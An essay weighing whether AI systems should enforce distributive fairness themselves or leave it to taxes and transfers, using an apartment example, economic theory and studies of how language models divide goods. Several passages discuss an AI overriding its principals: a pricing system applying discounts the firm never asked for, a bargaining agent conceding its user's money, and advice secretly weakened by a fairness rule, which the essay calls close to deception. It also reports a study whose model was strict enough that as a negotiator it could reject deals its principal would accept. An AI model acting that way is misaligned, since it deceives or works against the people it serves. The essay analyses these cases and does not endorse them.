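# Should aligned AI enforce distributive fairness itself or leave it to institutions?

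## The question and the two designs

AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or public housing, and what price a customer sees. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that machine learning in social settings always amounts to allocating something scarce. That raises a question of distributive fairness, which means fairness in how people share benefits and burdens. An AI system could favour fairer distributions itself, or it could leave that to public institutions such as the tax system. Economists and philosophers have debated the same question about courts, regulators and private citizens for decades.

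### One apartment, two applicants

Suppose an AI system has one apartment to assign. Whoever gets it pays no rent and may not sell or sublet it. Ana, a high earner, would be willing to pay $3,000 for it, and Ben, a low earner, would be willing to pay $1,200.

In the built-in design, each AI system follows a rule to give up some efficiency for a fairer distribution, so the apartment goes to Ben. In the institutional design, AI systems act efficiently or serve their users within the law, so the apartment goes to Ana, who would pay more for it. Public institutions correct the distribution through taxes and transfers (payments such as cash benefits), and Ben's share has to reach him that way.

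If Ana pays Ben $2,000, she is $1,000 ahead, and Ben has $2,000 instead of an apartment worth $1,200 to him. Both do better than under the built-in design. If no transfer comes, Ben has nothing. In real life, people like Ana would pay people like Ben through a tax office. The dispute between the two designs is largely about whether that transfer would happen.

Without the ban on subletting, Ben could take the apartment and sell his place to Ana for $2,000, so giving him the apartment would amount to giving him the transfer. The two designs lead to different results when people cannot easily trade what the system hands out, as is usually the case with public housing, school places or medical appointments.

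If the $2,000 transfer has a 60 percent chance of arriving, Ben gets $1,200 on average, exactly what the apartment is worth to him. Above 60 percent, he gains on average from the institutional design, though he might reasonably want better odds because he will still have bills to pay if the money doesn't arrive. If the payment is less than $1,200, he is worse off under the institutional design even if the payment is certain.

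*Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow, 2022) describes the longstanding standard view among legal scholars and economists that governments should redistribute only through taxes and transfers, because those are the most efficient means. Liscow accepts this view in theory but rejects it in practice, because many voters resist redistribution through taxes while supporting it in the form of housing, food or transport. The objection is that Ben might never receive the money if voters resist the taxes and transfers meant to provide it.

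Even if the transfer does come, it settles much of the dispute but not all of it. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that innovation followed by redistribution is not enough where AI shapes major institutions. Designers have early chances to prevent inequality that nobody has later, and money does not repair everything, in particular a person's self-respect. Ben might prefer a home he got on his own claim to $2,000 in compensation for not getting it.

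### Measuring what Ana and Ben gain

The figures of $3,000 and $1,200 are the most Ana and Ben, respectively, would pay for the apartment. Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so Ben may need the apartment more than Ana does and still name the lower figure because he has less money. Surplus is what people gain from an outcome, valued in money by their willingness to pay, minus its costs. Assigning the apartment costs nothing, and a transfer leaves the surplus unchanged because one person receives what another pays.

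| Outcome | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Surplus | Total if Ben's dollars count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets the apartment | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | 3,600 |
| Ana gets it and pays nothing | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | 3,000 |
| Ana gets it and pays Ben $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 7,000 |

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Giving Ben the apartment is not Pareto efficient if Ana can pay him, since both would gain if she took it and paid him $2,000. If she cannot pay him, the same outcome is efficient, because moving the apartment to Ana would hurt Ben. Whether the built-in design wastes anything therefore depends on whether such a payment is possible.

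Pareto efficiency is also a weak standard. It is met even if Ana takes the apartment and Ben gets nothing, since any dollar for Ben would have to come from Ana. Rosenfeld and Xu therefore split the problem into efficiency (how to reach a Pareto efficient state) and equity (which of the many such states to prefer). Markets can help with efficiency but offer little guidance on equity. Under strong assumptions, economists can prove that a society can combine an efficient market with any distribution it likes if it first transfers the right sums between people.

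A different test, hypothetical compensation, compares two outcomes directly and counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Moving the apartment from Ben to Ana passes because she gains $3,000 and he loses $1,200, so she could cover his loss and still be $1,800 better off. It passes even if she pays him nothing. Much of the unease about "efficient" policies comes from the possibility that the losers will go uncompensated.

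The same gap can arise across a whole economy. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which wages rise for one group of workers and fall for another as firms adopt AI. Total output grows, so everyone could end up better off, but only if the gainers transfer part of their gain to the losers. In the model, people work the same amount whatever the tax, so redistribution doesn't reduce output. Ana's payment to Ben doesn't reduce output either, which makes the institutional design look somewhat better than it would in practice, since real taxes discourage some work.

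A decision-maker needs welfare weights to compare outcomes in which one person gains and another loses. A welfare weight is the value they place on one more dollar for a particular person, usually higher for poorer people. If a dollar counts the same for Ana and Ben, Ana should get the apartment even without a transfer. If a dollar counts more than two and a half times as much for Ben as for Ana ($3,000 divided by $1,200), Ben should get it, unless a transfer is coming. With the $2,000 transfer, giving Ana the apartment is better at any positive weights, because both people prefer that outcome.

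The weight on Ben's dollars also changes how likely the payment must be to justify the institutional design. A decision-maker who counts Ben's dollars triple should accept a 15 percent chance of the $2,000 payment, because the average weighted total then equals the 3,600 from giving Ben the apartment. The required chance rises with Ben's weight but never exceeds 60 percent, where Ben himself breaks even. In this toy case, even someone who cares a great deal about Ben can favour the institutional design without being certain of the payment.

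Rosenfeld and Xu point out that equal weights are also a value judgement, and that a developer who trains a model to maximise average accuracy has in effect made it. They imagine a school that uses a predictive model to choose students for extra help with a graduation exam. If the school selects students only by how likely the help is to work, it maximises the number of successes but ignores which students get the help and how much each would gain from passing.

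### What both designs can require

Suppose the system gives the apartment to whoever would pay most. It can apply that rule identically to every applicant, ignore race and sex, report everyone's offer honestly and comply with housing law, and Ben will still lose to almost any high earner who applies. Non-discrimination is about equal treatment under a rule, while distributive fairness is about how well off the rule leaves people. Supporters of either design can insist on non-discrimination, honesty and legal compliance, so a system's failure at one of them is not evidence for or against the built-in design.

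*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives an example of such a failure. A developer who wants an unbiased résumé screener removes race from the training data. The system still makes biased recommendations because it uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. The developer would want to fix this regardless of their views on taxes and transfers.

The line between anti-discrimination and distributive fairness blurs in places. Gabriel contrasts two readings of anti-discrimination law, one that requires only equal treatment at the moment of decision and one that aims to remove substantive inequality between social groups. He favours the substantive reading for AI systems that perform key social functions, and accepting it is a step towards distributive fairness. Still, a system could satisfy that reading, with every group doing equally well on average, and leave the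 poor members of each group with nothing.

### What "aligned" leaves open

People usually call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals they want it to pursue, but this doesn't specify whose goals those are. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the broader goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. A directly aligned system picks Ana if it works for a landlord who wants reliable, well-paid tenants, and Ben if it works for a charity that houses low earners. It needs no distributive principle of its own to pick Ben.

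A system can also follow rules set by its developer. Developers publish many of these rules in model specifications, which are documents stating how their AI models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec in roughly those terms in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) serves the same purpose for Anthropic's Claude models. Such rules need not aim directly at the good of society. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, it would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

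Even a system that serves society at large needs a formula for what society wants, and the usual formulas give different answers. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian standard, which adds up everyone's utility, and a Rawlsian one, after the philosopher John Rawls, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person. If an extra dollar adds the same utility for everyone, the utilitarian standard reduces to efficiency and selects Ana. If a dollar adds more for a poor person, it may select Ben. The Rawlsian standard selects Ben if there is no transfer, and Ana if she will pay him $2,000.

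Korinek and Balwit do not expect a society to agree on a complete ranking of outcomes. Under their practical standard, a socially aligned system has to respect only the comparisons on which people broadly agree. In the apartment case, nearly everyone could agree that Ana with the apartment and Ben with $2,000 is better than Ben with the apartment and Ana with nothing. Far fewer would agree on how to rank Ben with the apartment against Ana with the apartment and no payment to Ben. A system faces this second comparison when it has to assign an apartment but cannot order a transfer. People who want AI to be aligned with society can therefore favor either design.

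### Four roles for the system

The right design may depend on what the system is doing and for whom. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot how to write a strong application. The system is acting as an adviser, so it influences the outcome only through what it tells her, and she makes the decision. A fairness rule could make the system give her weaker advice, which is close to deception unless the system tells her it is doing so. The system could instead tell her that other applicants may need the place more, which is honest but probably changes very little.

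Now suppose that Ben has first claim on the apartment and Ana sends an AI system to negotiate with him. Ana is the system's principal, the person or organisation it represents. Any payment between $1,200 and $3,000 leaves both of them better off than if Ben moves in, and the surplus is $3,000 whatever payment they agree on. A rule that made Ana's system concede more to Ben would therefore not reduce the surplus, but it would cost Ana money, and she could switch to a system without the rule. Askell and colleagues want Claude, in this role, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

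An AI that sets prices for a firm deals with many customers at once. A landlord's pricing system might set the rent at $3,000, which Ana would pay and Ben could not, or it might follow a rule that gives low earners a discount. The firm's owners pay for the discount, at least at first, and a rival whose system has no such rule keeps the extra revenue. A firm can choose to offer the discount, as some museums and transit companies do. Under the built-in design, the AI system would apply it whether or not the firm had asked.

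The case for a distributive rule looks strongest when the system allocates resources for a public body. Gabriel's examples include algorithms that help determine who receives welfare support and access to public housing. A housing office has no private stake in preferring Ana, and it may already have a legal duty to consider need. In this role, the two designs can produce nearly the same results. If officials instruct the system to rank applicants by need, it gives Ben the apartment by serving its user, and the officials can change the instruction later. The built-in design differs only when the system would favour Ben without such an instruction or against a contrary one.

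An allocator without clear instructions still distributes things, possibly in a way that nobody chose. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 small division problems that had been used in earlier studies of people. Each problem listed a few individuals, what each good was worth to each of them, and sometimes a sum of money to divide. The researchers asked for the fairest division and ran each problem 100 times per model. Human participants had often chosen the division with the smallest gap between the best-off and worst-off individuals, and used the money to narrow that gap. The models rarely chose that division, and only GPT-4o made much use of the money. But when the researchers offered a menu of finished divisions instead, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the more equal ones. Those models are long out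 of date, and their successors may behave quite differently. Still, a housing office should worry that changing only the wording of the task changed who got what.

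## Fairness rules inside an AI system and what they do

The built-in design requires a developer to turn "favour fairer distributions" into something a computer can calculate. The table gives four ways to do this, where u is how well off a person ends up, in dollars, and w is that person's welfare weight.

| Rule | What the system maximises | Limit on its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-weighted sum | w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ | None |
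| Guaranteed minimum | Surplus | Every person's u must be at least m |
| Maximin | The smallest u | None |
| Group parity | Accuracy or profit | Average results for two groups may differ by at most ε |

Rosenfeld and Xu recommend the weighted sum as a general objective for machine learning in social settings. A planner picks the weights, which leaves open who the planner should be. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that one can also start from a system's decisions and work out weights that would make them optimal. For example, a system that gives Ana the apartment with no payment to Ben acts as if a dollar for Ben counted at most two and a half times as much as a dollar for Ana. An auditor could work out these weights even if the developer never thought about them.

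### The rules applied to the apartment

Suppose Ana has $90,000 a year and Ben has $25,000. If Ben gets the apartment, they end up with $90,000 and $26,200. If Ana gets it, they end up with $93,000 and $25,000.

One simple way to weight the sum is to make each person's weight inversely proportional to their income. Ben's dollars then count 3.6 times as much as Ana's, so he gets the apartment. If Ben earned $40,000, his dollars would count only 2.25 times as much, and Ana would get it.

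With a guaranteed minimum, who gets the apartment depends on the level of the minimum. If it is $26,000, the system has to give the apartment to Ben. If it is $24,000, he is already above it, so the system gives the apartment to Ana because that produces the larger surplus. If it is $30,000, neither outcome meets it, so the developer needs a fallback.

Under maximin, the Rawlsian standard, Ben gets the apartment when no payment is possible. He would still get it if it were worth $50,000 to Ana and $1 to him, which is hard to accept even for someone who cares a lot about the worst off.

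If the system can also order Ana to pay Ben up to $3,000, the amount that would cancel her gain from getting the apartment, all three rules give her the apartment because that leaves more to share. The weighted sum and maximin both set the payment at $3,000, so Ben ends up with $28,000. A minimum of $26,000 requires a payment of only $1,000, which leaves Ben $200 worse off than if he had got the apartment. A housing office's ranking system usually can't order such payments because it controls only the apartments.

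### Why group parity is not a theory of distributive justice

Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on group parity. For a lender, the "result" in the table can be each group's approval rate, the approval rate among its creditworthy applicants, or its error rate. A smaller ε makes the rule stricter.

Parity requires two numbers to match, but it doesn't specify what people should have or why, as a theory of distributive justice does. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, then switches to a rule that approves 40 of each. The gap closes, but 20 men and 10 women lose a loan and nobody gains one. The approval rate also doesn't measure how much a loan would help the people who get it, or whether they are rich or poor.

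Requiring parity doesn't determine which number should match, either. Hu and Chen cite earlier proofs that no system can satisfy all the popular metrics at once, so someone has to choose among them on other grounds. Rosenfeld and Xu criticise fairness constraints for narrowing the policymaker's job to deciding what to equalise.

One response is to derive the metric from a theory. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) does this for sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. Its metric requires the same share of each group to be above a threshold. The paper acknowledges that a system could satisfy this metric by lowering that share in every group, which is the opposite of what a sufficientarian wants.

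### Levelling down

Philosophers call it levelling down when a change makes things more equal by hurting the better off without helping anyone. Hu and Chen gave an early proof that fairness constraints can do this, or even make both groups worse off. They studied a classifier that separates applicants with a straight boundary, and they measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who got a favourable decision. Tightening the constraint never made the classifier more accurate, and in some cases it left both groups with fewer favourable decisions. They found such cases in a standard dataset of census records, but their proof does not establish how common they are.

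Later work suggests that the danger is real but that better design can often avoid it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations of a platform that had to show an important ad equally to men and women. When competition from other advertisers strongly affected delivery, the platform's best response was to show the ad to fewer men, which did not help women. The effect disappeared once the platform also had to keep the total number of ad views unchanged.

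Something similar happened at Meta. In 2022 the company settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads, and it built a system that adjusts bids until an ad's audience roughly matches the race and gender mix of the people eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with the system and one without. The system did what the settlement required. The racial mismatch was above 10 percent in all 18 race comparisons without it and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. But the ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by about 12 percent. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of ads for a hair product, and in four of them both groups saw the ad less with the system on.

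Imana and colleagues then tested a much simpler method, splitting each ad's $20 budget equally among four groups (Black and white men and women) and running a separate campaign for each. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Much of the harm therefore came from how Meta pursued parity.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives another reason not to overstate the problem. Tomar tested several fairness methods on US census data. The worst of them sets a different cut-off for each group until error rates match, and it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-served subgroup. But an auditor who rejected any accuracy loss above one point would have ruled out over 98 percent of the cases in which this method narrowed a gap. In the remaining cases, some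 subgroup was worse off 61.7 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent when Tomar reran the unadjusted model with only the random seed changed, and the sample was too small to distinguish the two figures.

A developer can also replace the limit on the gap between groups with a minimum for each group. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a software toolkit, gives the example of a medical classifier that must detect at least 70 percent of true cases in every group. This applies the guaranteed minimum to groups instead of individuals, and the system can't meet it by making the better-served group worse off. The minimum has limits when the good is scarce, because some losses are unavoidable under any rule, as when two applicants need the same apartment. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these losses from levelling down caused by a fairness method.

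The best version of the built-in design therefore uses weights or minimums and leaves parity to anti-discrimination law. The objections below apply even to that version.

### Many systems, one distribution

Distributive fairness is about people's overall position in society, but each AI system handles a small part of it. Suppose a system assigns berths at a marina using maximin, the rule that favours the worst off. It compares only the applicants, so it gives the berth to the one with the cheapest yacht and ignores people who don't own a boat. If the marina also gives that applicant a discount and cuts its cleaners' hours to pay for it, the rule has moved money from cleaners to a yacht owner.

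Better data would help, but many people would not want a marina to have it. A system that uses only this year's income will treat a medical student with rich parents as poorer than a cleaner in her fifties. To compare them better, it would need information about their savings, family and prospects.

This problem gets worse when many systems act at once. Imana and colleagues cite work by Dwork and Ilvento showing that a system can be unfair as a whole even if every component is fair. For example, suppose ten services (rent, electricity, insurance and so on) each use an AI pricing system that gives low earners a discount, and each reduces the discount by 3 cents for every extra dollar the customer earns. Ben uses all ten. If he earns another $1,000, he loses $300 in discounts. If he also pays 25 percent in tax, he keeps $450 instead of $750.

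Ben's marginal tax rate, the share he loses of each extra dollar he earns, has risen from 25 to 55 percent, though nobody chose that total. The 30 points added by the discounts are an implicit tax, a loss that arises when a price or benefit depends on income. This loss weakens his reason to earn more just as an ordinary tax would.

Governments can make the same mistake by stacking benefits that shrink as income rises, but a finance ministry can add up the rates and has the authority to change them. Ten competing firms would each have to find out what the other nine charge Ben, and sharing that information could breach privacy or competition law.

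The discounts add up just as haphazardly. Ben gets ten, while an equally poor neighbour who uses two of the services gets two. A rule that doesn't depend on income, such as a discount for wheelchair users, avoids the implicit tax because the discount doesn't shrink when the user earns more. But each developer still has to guess what the others have done.

### Users who lose can leave

Suppose a service costs $100 per customer to provide, and its AI pricing system charges 50 high earners $110 so that it can charge 50 low earners $90. A rival charges everyone $100. If 25 of the high earners move to the rival, the 25 who stay have to pay $120 each to fund the same discounts, so they would save twice as much by switching. Unless the owners are willing to lose money, the low earners eventually pay $100 too, and the fairness rule stays in the software without redistributing anything.

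Bargaining agents have the same weakness, because Ana could stop using one that concedes money to Ben. Only people who approve of the rule or don't know about it will keep such agents, so those people bear the cost, whether or not they are rich.

It is unclear how many people would leave. Imana and colleagues cite research in which fairness constraints discouraged advertisers from taking part in a market, and the 12 percent cost increase they measured at Meta gives advertisers a reason to look elsewhere. There is less evidence for language models. Rosenfeld and Xu note that alignment research has largely overlooked users' ability to choose which model they work with. Many people might stay out of habit, especially if the rule costs them only a few dollars a month.

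Some systems don't face this problem. Ana can't take her application to a rival housing office, and if a law imposed the same rule on every pricing system, she would have nowhere cheaper to go. So the built-in design is most stable where a public body runs the system or the law requires the rule. In both cases it depends on public institutions, although it was meant to work without them.

### How language models divide things now

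Most language models have no explicit distributive rule like those in the table, but they still make distributive choices when asked. Researchers have tested them in the roles of a divider of goods, a manager, a charity officer and a person with a stake in the outcome.

Hosseini and Khanna sometimes found a wide gap between people and models. In one problem, 32.6 percent of people chose the perfectly equal division, which GPT-4o produced once in 100 attempts and the other three models never produced. The models seem to have failed partly because they couldn't find the equal division, which would fit the better results when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only had to pick from a menu. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely leads to an equal division. Even when the prompt told GPT-4o that it cared about minimising inequality, it succeeded in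 only about 17 percent of its responses.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each assign a long series of maths and general-knowledge questions to 12 workers of differing ability. The researchers scored equality from 0 to 1 by how evenly the work was spread, and efficiency by correct answers relative to cost. Random assignment scored 0.817 on equality, and every model scored lower, from 0.637 for Kimi K2 down to 0.415 for GPT-5.

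Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put output ahead of equality. That may be too generous, because the models weren't very good at output either. A simple formula that favoured the best performers scored 122 on efficiency, while the best model scored 69. The models could see only the last three rounds, which probably lowered their scores. The study is also weak evidence about how these systems would treat people, because the workers were smaller AI models and each extra task was counted as a benefit to the worker who received it.

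*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories in the requests also differed, equal splits became rare and the average racial gap in funding rose from $36 to $121.

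The reason for the need mattered far more. People whose trouble came from outside, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than people who had, for example, quit a job. Those people got $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking, though saying they were in recovery raised the amount by $795. The models could follow this rule even if no developer chose it. It resembles the way people judge welfare claimants in surveys, and it conflicts with maximin, under which the cause of someone's poverty is irrelevant. Lukk does not recommend it. A charity that wants to help whoever has least would have to instruct the model to ignore blame and check that it did.

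Models behave differently again when they have a stake in the outcome. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions that 150 people had already answered. Each model played one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. In one version, it could see how much the others valued their bundles and could swap with one of them. When a swap would benefit both sides, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80 percent of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

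Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question also changed the models' standard of fairness. When asked whether their share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal share or with what the others had, but when asked whether they wanted to swap, their reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted its share in 30 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for people. A negotiating agent that strict could reject deals its principal would gladly accept.

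### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods in which every AI agent worked for a person and none was instructed to make the overall distribution fairer. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

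The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey on all four. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

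In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic compared sales of the same item across runs and estimated that Opus got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap was more than a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bike for $65, while in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

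Participants barely noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated individual deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and those by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

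The study was also limited to volunteers from a single AI company, who traded with colleagues and spent money their employer had given them. The mixed runs were simulations, so nobody lost money to a better agent. The price estimates are based on completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding good opportunities.

Even so, the experiment supports part of the case for the institutional design. Agents that served only their principals found many worthwhile trades, and the price of a bike, like Ana's payment to Ben, doesn't change the surplus. But the institutional design relies on someone correcting the distribution afterwards, and that would be difficult here. If richer people bought better agents, they would gain a few dollars on each of many small transactions. The tax office seldom learns of used bike sales, and it doesn't tax a buyer for getting a good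 price. The losers are unlikely to demand a remedy if they think their deals were fair.

A fairness rule inside the agents would not obviously do better. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the people with Haiku were no poorer than the people with Opus. A rule that made Opus concede to weaker agents would have evened out the bargaining without directing money to people in need. In the all-Opus runs, everyone had the same model, and no agent had to work against its own principal.

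## The second welfare theorem and what it assumes

The agents in Project Deal traded from starting budgets that Anthropic had chosen. The second welfare theorem is the classic reason for thinking that a society can change what people start with and then leave the trading alone. It therefore supports leaving distributive fairness to institutions, though less strongly than it seems to.

### The two theorems

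A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and an allocation of goods in which each firm makes as much profit as it can at those prices, each person has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and supply equals demand in every market.

Under the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that each person would always welcome some small change in what they consume. *Econ 603* (Börgers 2021) gives the standard proof. Suppose another allocation made someone better off and nobody worse off. That person's new bundle must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. At equilibrium prices, the new allocation would then cost more in total than anything the economy can produce, so it is impossible.

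Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation a society might want can be made a competitive equilibrium by some set of prices and transfers, if preferences and production are convex (a condition explained below) and some technical conditions hold. Each person's transfer equals the cost of the bundle meant for them minus the value of what they already own, and the transfers add up to zero. The transfers must be lump-sum, meaning that people cannot change them by behaving differently.

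### An example with two goods

Suppose Ana owns 8 units of food and 6 of fuel, while Ben owns 2 of food and 4 of fuel. Each gets a utility of √(xy) from x units of food and y of fuel. Suppose also that there are thousands of people like each of them, which makes it plausible that neither can influence prices.

People with this utility spend half their wealth on each good. There is as much food as fuel, so both must sell at the same price, say $1 a unit. Ana's goods are worth $14, so she ends up with 7 units of each. Ben's are worth $6, so he ends up with 3 of each. Both gain from the trade. If the state first moves $4 from Ana to Ben, each has $10 to spend and ends up with 5 units of each good after trading in the same market.

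| | Ana's food and fuel | Ben's food and fuel | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 8 and 6 | 2 and 4 | 6.93 | 2.83 |
| Trade | 7 and 7 | 3 and 3 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Transfer of $4, then trade | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Trade with fuel fixed at $1.20 | 7.6 and 6.33 | 2.4 and 3.67 | 6.94 | 2.97 |

Prices of $1 keep the equal allocation in place because neither person can afford anything better. Ben prefers only bundles with utility above 5. Since √(xy) is never greater than the average of x and y, any such bundle contains more than 10 units and costs more than $10. Economists call these supporting prices. The general proof finds them by comparing two sets, the totals of goods the economy can produce and the totals that would be enough to make someone better off without hurting anyone. If the allocation is efficient, the sets don't overlap. If both are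 also convex, a straight line (or a plane, with more goods) fits between them, and its slope gives the prices.

The last row of the table shows what happens if an AI system running the market tries to help Ben by raising the price of the fuel he sells. At $1.20, Ana buys a third of a unit instead of a whole one, and both do worse than in the ordinary market. The best price for Ben is about $1.07, which raises his utility only from 3 to 3.02. The system could help him much more by ordering Ana to hand over goods, but that would be a transfer.

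### From the theorem to the institutional design

The argument from the theorem to the institutional design needs several premises:

1. What matters about a distribution is what people end up with, not how they got it.
2. For any inefficient outcome, there is an efficient one that someone prefers and nobody likes less.
3. With the right lump-sum transfers, competitive markets can reach any efficient outcome.
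4. AI systems that act efficiently or serve their users will behave like traders in a competitive market.
5. The state can make the transfers, and it will.

If all five premises are true, a fairness rule inside an AI system is at best unnecessary. The theorem establishes only the premise about what markets can achieve, and only under its own assumptions. Gabriel's point about self-respect challenges the premise that only end results matter. Whether governments actually compensate losers depends on politics, so a theorem about markets cannot establish that they do.

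### How well real markets fit

Preferences are convex if someone who likes two bundles equally also likes a mixture of them at least as much. Production is convex only if larger firms have no cost advantage. Börgers calls the assumption about production very restrictive, and AI shows why. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that training a large model has high fixed costs, while running it has mostly variable ones. If training costs $1 billion and each query costs a cent, a competitive price would be about a cent, and the developer would never recover the billion. So no competitive equilibrium can support an allocation in which the model exists, however useful it is.

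Markets are complete if people can trade everything they care about, including future goods and protection against risk. Nobody can insure themselves before birth against low earning power, and a young translator can't insure 40 years of wages against AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, add that people cannot fully trade some things they value, such as fair treatment or caring for their own children.

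The theorems also assume that everyone takes prices as given, whereas a landlord's pricing system sets them. Suppose a landlord has two empty apartments and a system that accurately predicts the most each applicant would pay. It charges Ana that maximum, $3,000, and Ben his, $1,200. The result is efficient, since both get a home, but the landlord takes the whole surplus. If the state then gives Ben money that raises his maximum to $1,500, the system raises his rent by $300. Shahidi and colleagues make the general point that more efficient pricing doesn't determine who gets the gains.

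Finally, there must be no unpriced external effects, meaning harms or benefits to outsiders that prices don't reflect. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When AI makes tailored applications almost effortless to write, each applicant has a reason to send more, and employers find it harder to pick the right person.

Most of these failures call for familiar remedies, such as competition law or a charge on the harmful activity, rather than a distributive rule inside AI systems. But they weaken the claim that such a rule must be wasteful. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency fails and nobody can repair it, meeting all the others may no longer be best. For example, a landlord who must charge everyone the same rent might set it at $3,000 and leave the second apartment empty. A rule requiring discounts for low earners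 would fill it. But the AI's developer would have to know that the landlord was holding apartments back, and a general rule to favour poorer people would also apply where no landlord was doing so.

### The state cannot see what it would need to tax

The $4 transfer in the example does no damage because it doesn't depend on anything Ana does. Börgers notes that real income taxes, sales taxes and social security payments are not lump-sum transfers, because they depend on what people earn or buy. The government would also need to know which efficient allocation it wanted and what everyone owned. Most people's most valuable asset is their ability to earn, which the government cannot observe.

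A tax office sees what people earn but not how much they could earn, so it can't distinguish someone with low earning power who works full time from one with high earning power who works little. James Mirrlees built the modern theory of income taxation on this problem in a 1971 paper.

Suppose Ana can earn $60 an hour and Ben $20. Both work 2,000 hours a year, so she earns $120,000 and he earns $40,000. The state wants to move $20,000 from her to him. If it knew how much each could earn an hour, it could charge Ana a fixed $20,000 whatever she did. She would still keep the full $60 from any extra hour of work.

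Since the state can observe only income, it charges $20,000 to everyone who earns more than $40,000 and pays $20,000 to everyone else. Ana can now work 667 hours, earn $40,000 and collect the payment. She ends up with $60,000 instead of $100,000, but she has 1,333 more free hours. Each hour of work she gives up costs her only $30, although it produced $60 of output. If she values her free time at $45 an hour, she will cut her hours. The economy loses $80,000 of output in exchange for free time worth $60,000, a net loss of $20,000. The state also now owes payments to both people and has no tax revenue to fund them.

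With this scheme, the state can move at most $10,000. Ana then has $110,000 if she works full time, or $50,000 plus free time worth $60,000 if she doesn't, so she is only just willing to keep working. Even a government with complete political freedom could not use this scheme to equalize their incomes.

Mirrlees analysed the general case, in which earning power varies across a population and the best tax balances the gains from redistribution against the work it discourages. He had expected to find an argument for high tax rates but did not find one. Later economists have derived much higher rates from different assumptions about how earning power varies and how strongly people respond to tax.

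Some lump-sum transfers exist, but they don't solve the problem. An equal cash payment to every adult is one, since nothing a person does changes the amount they receive. But if an equal charge on every adult funds the payment, no money moves from Ana to Ben, and if an income tax funds it, Ana again has a reason to work less.

An AI system might estimate people's earning power from school records and work histories, and the state could tax the estimate. This would come closer to a lump-sum tax at first. But once people knew about it, they would have a reason to do badly in exams, so the tax would depend on their choices. It would also tax a gifted teacher on what she could have earned as a banker.

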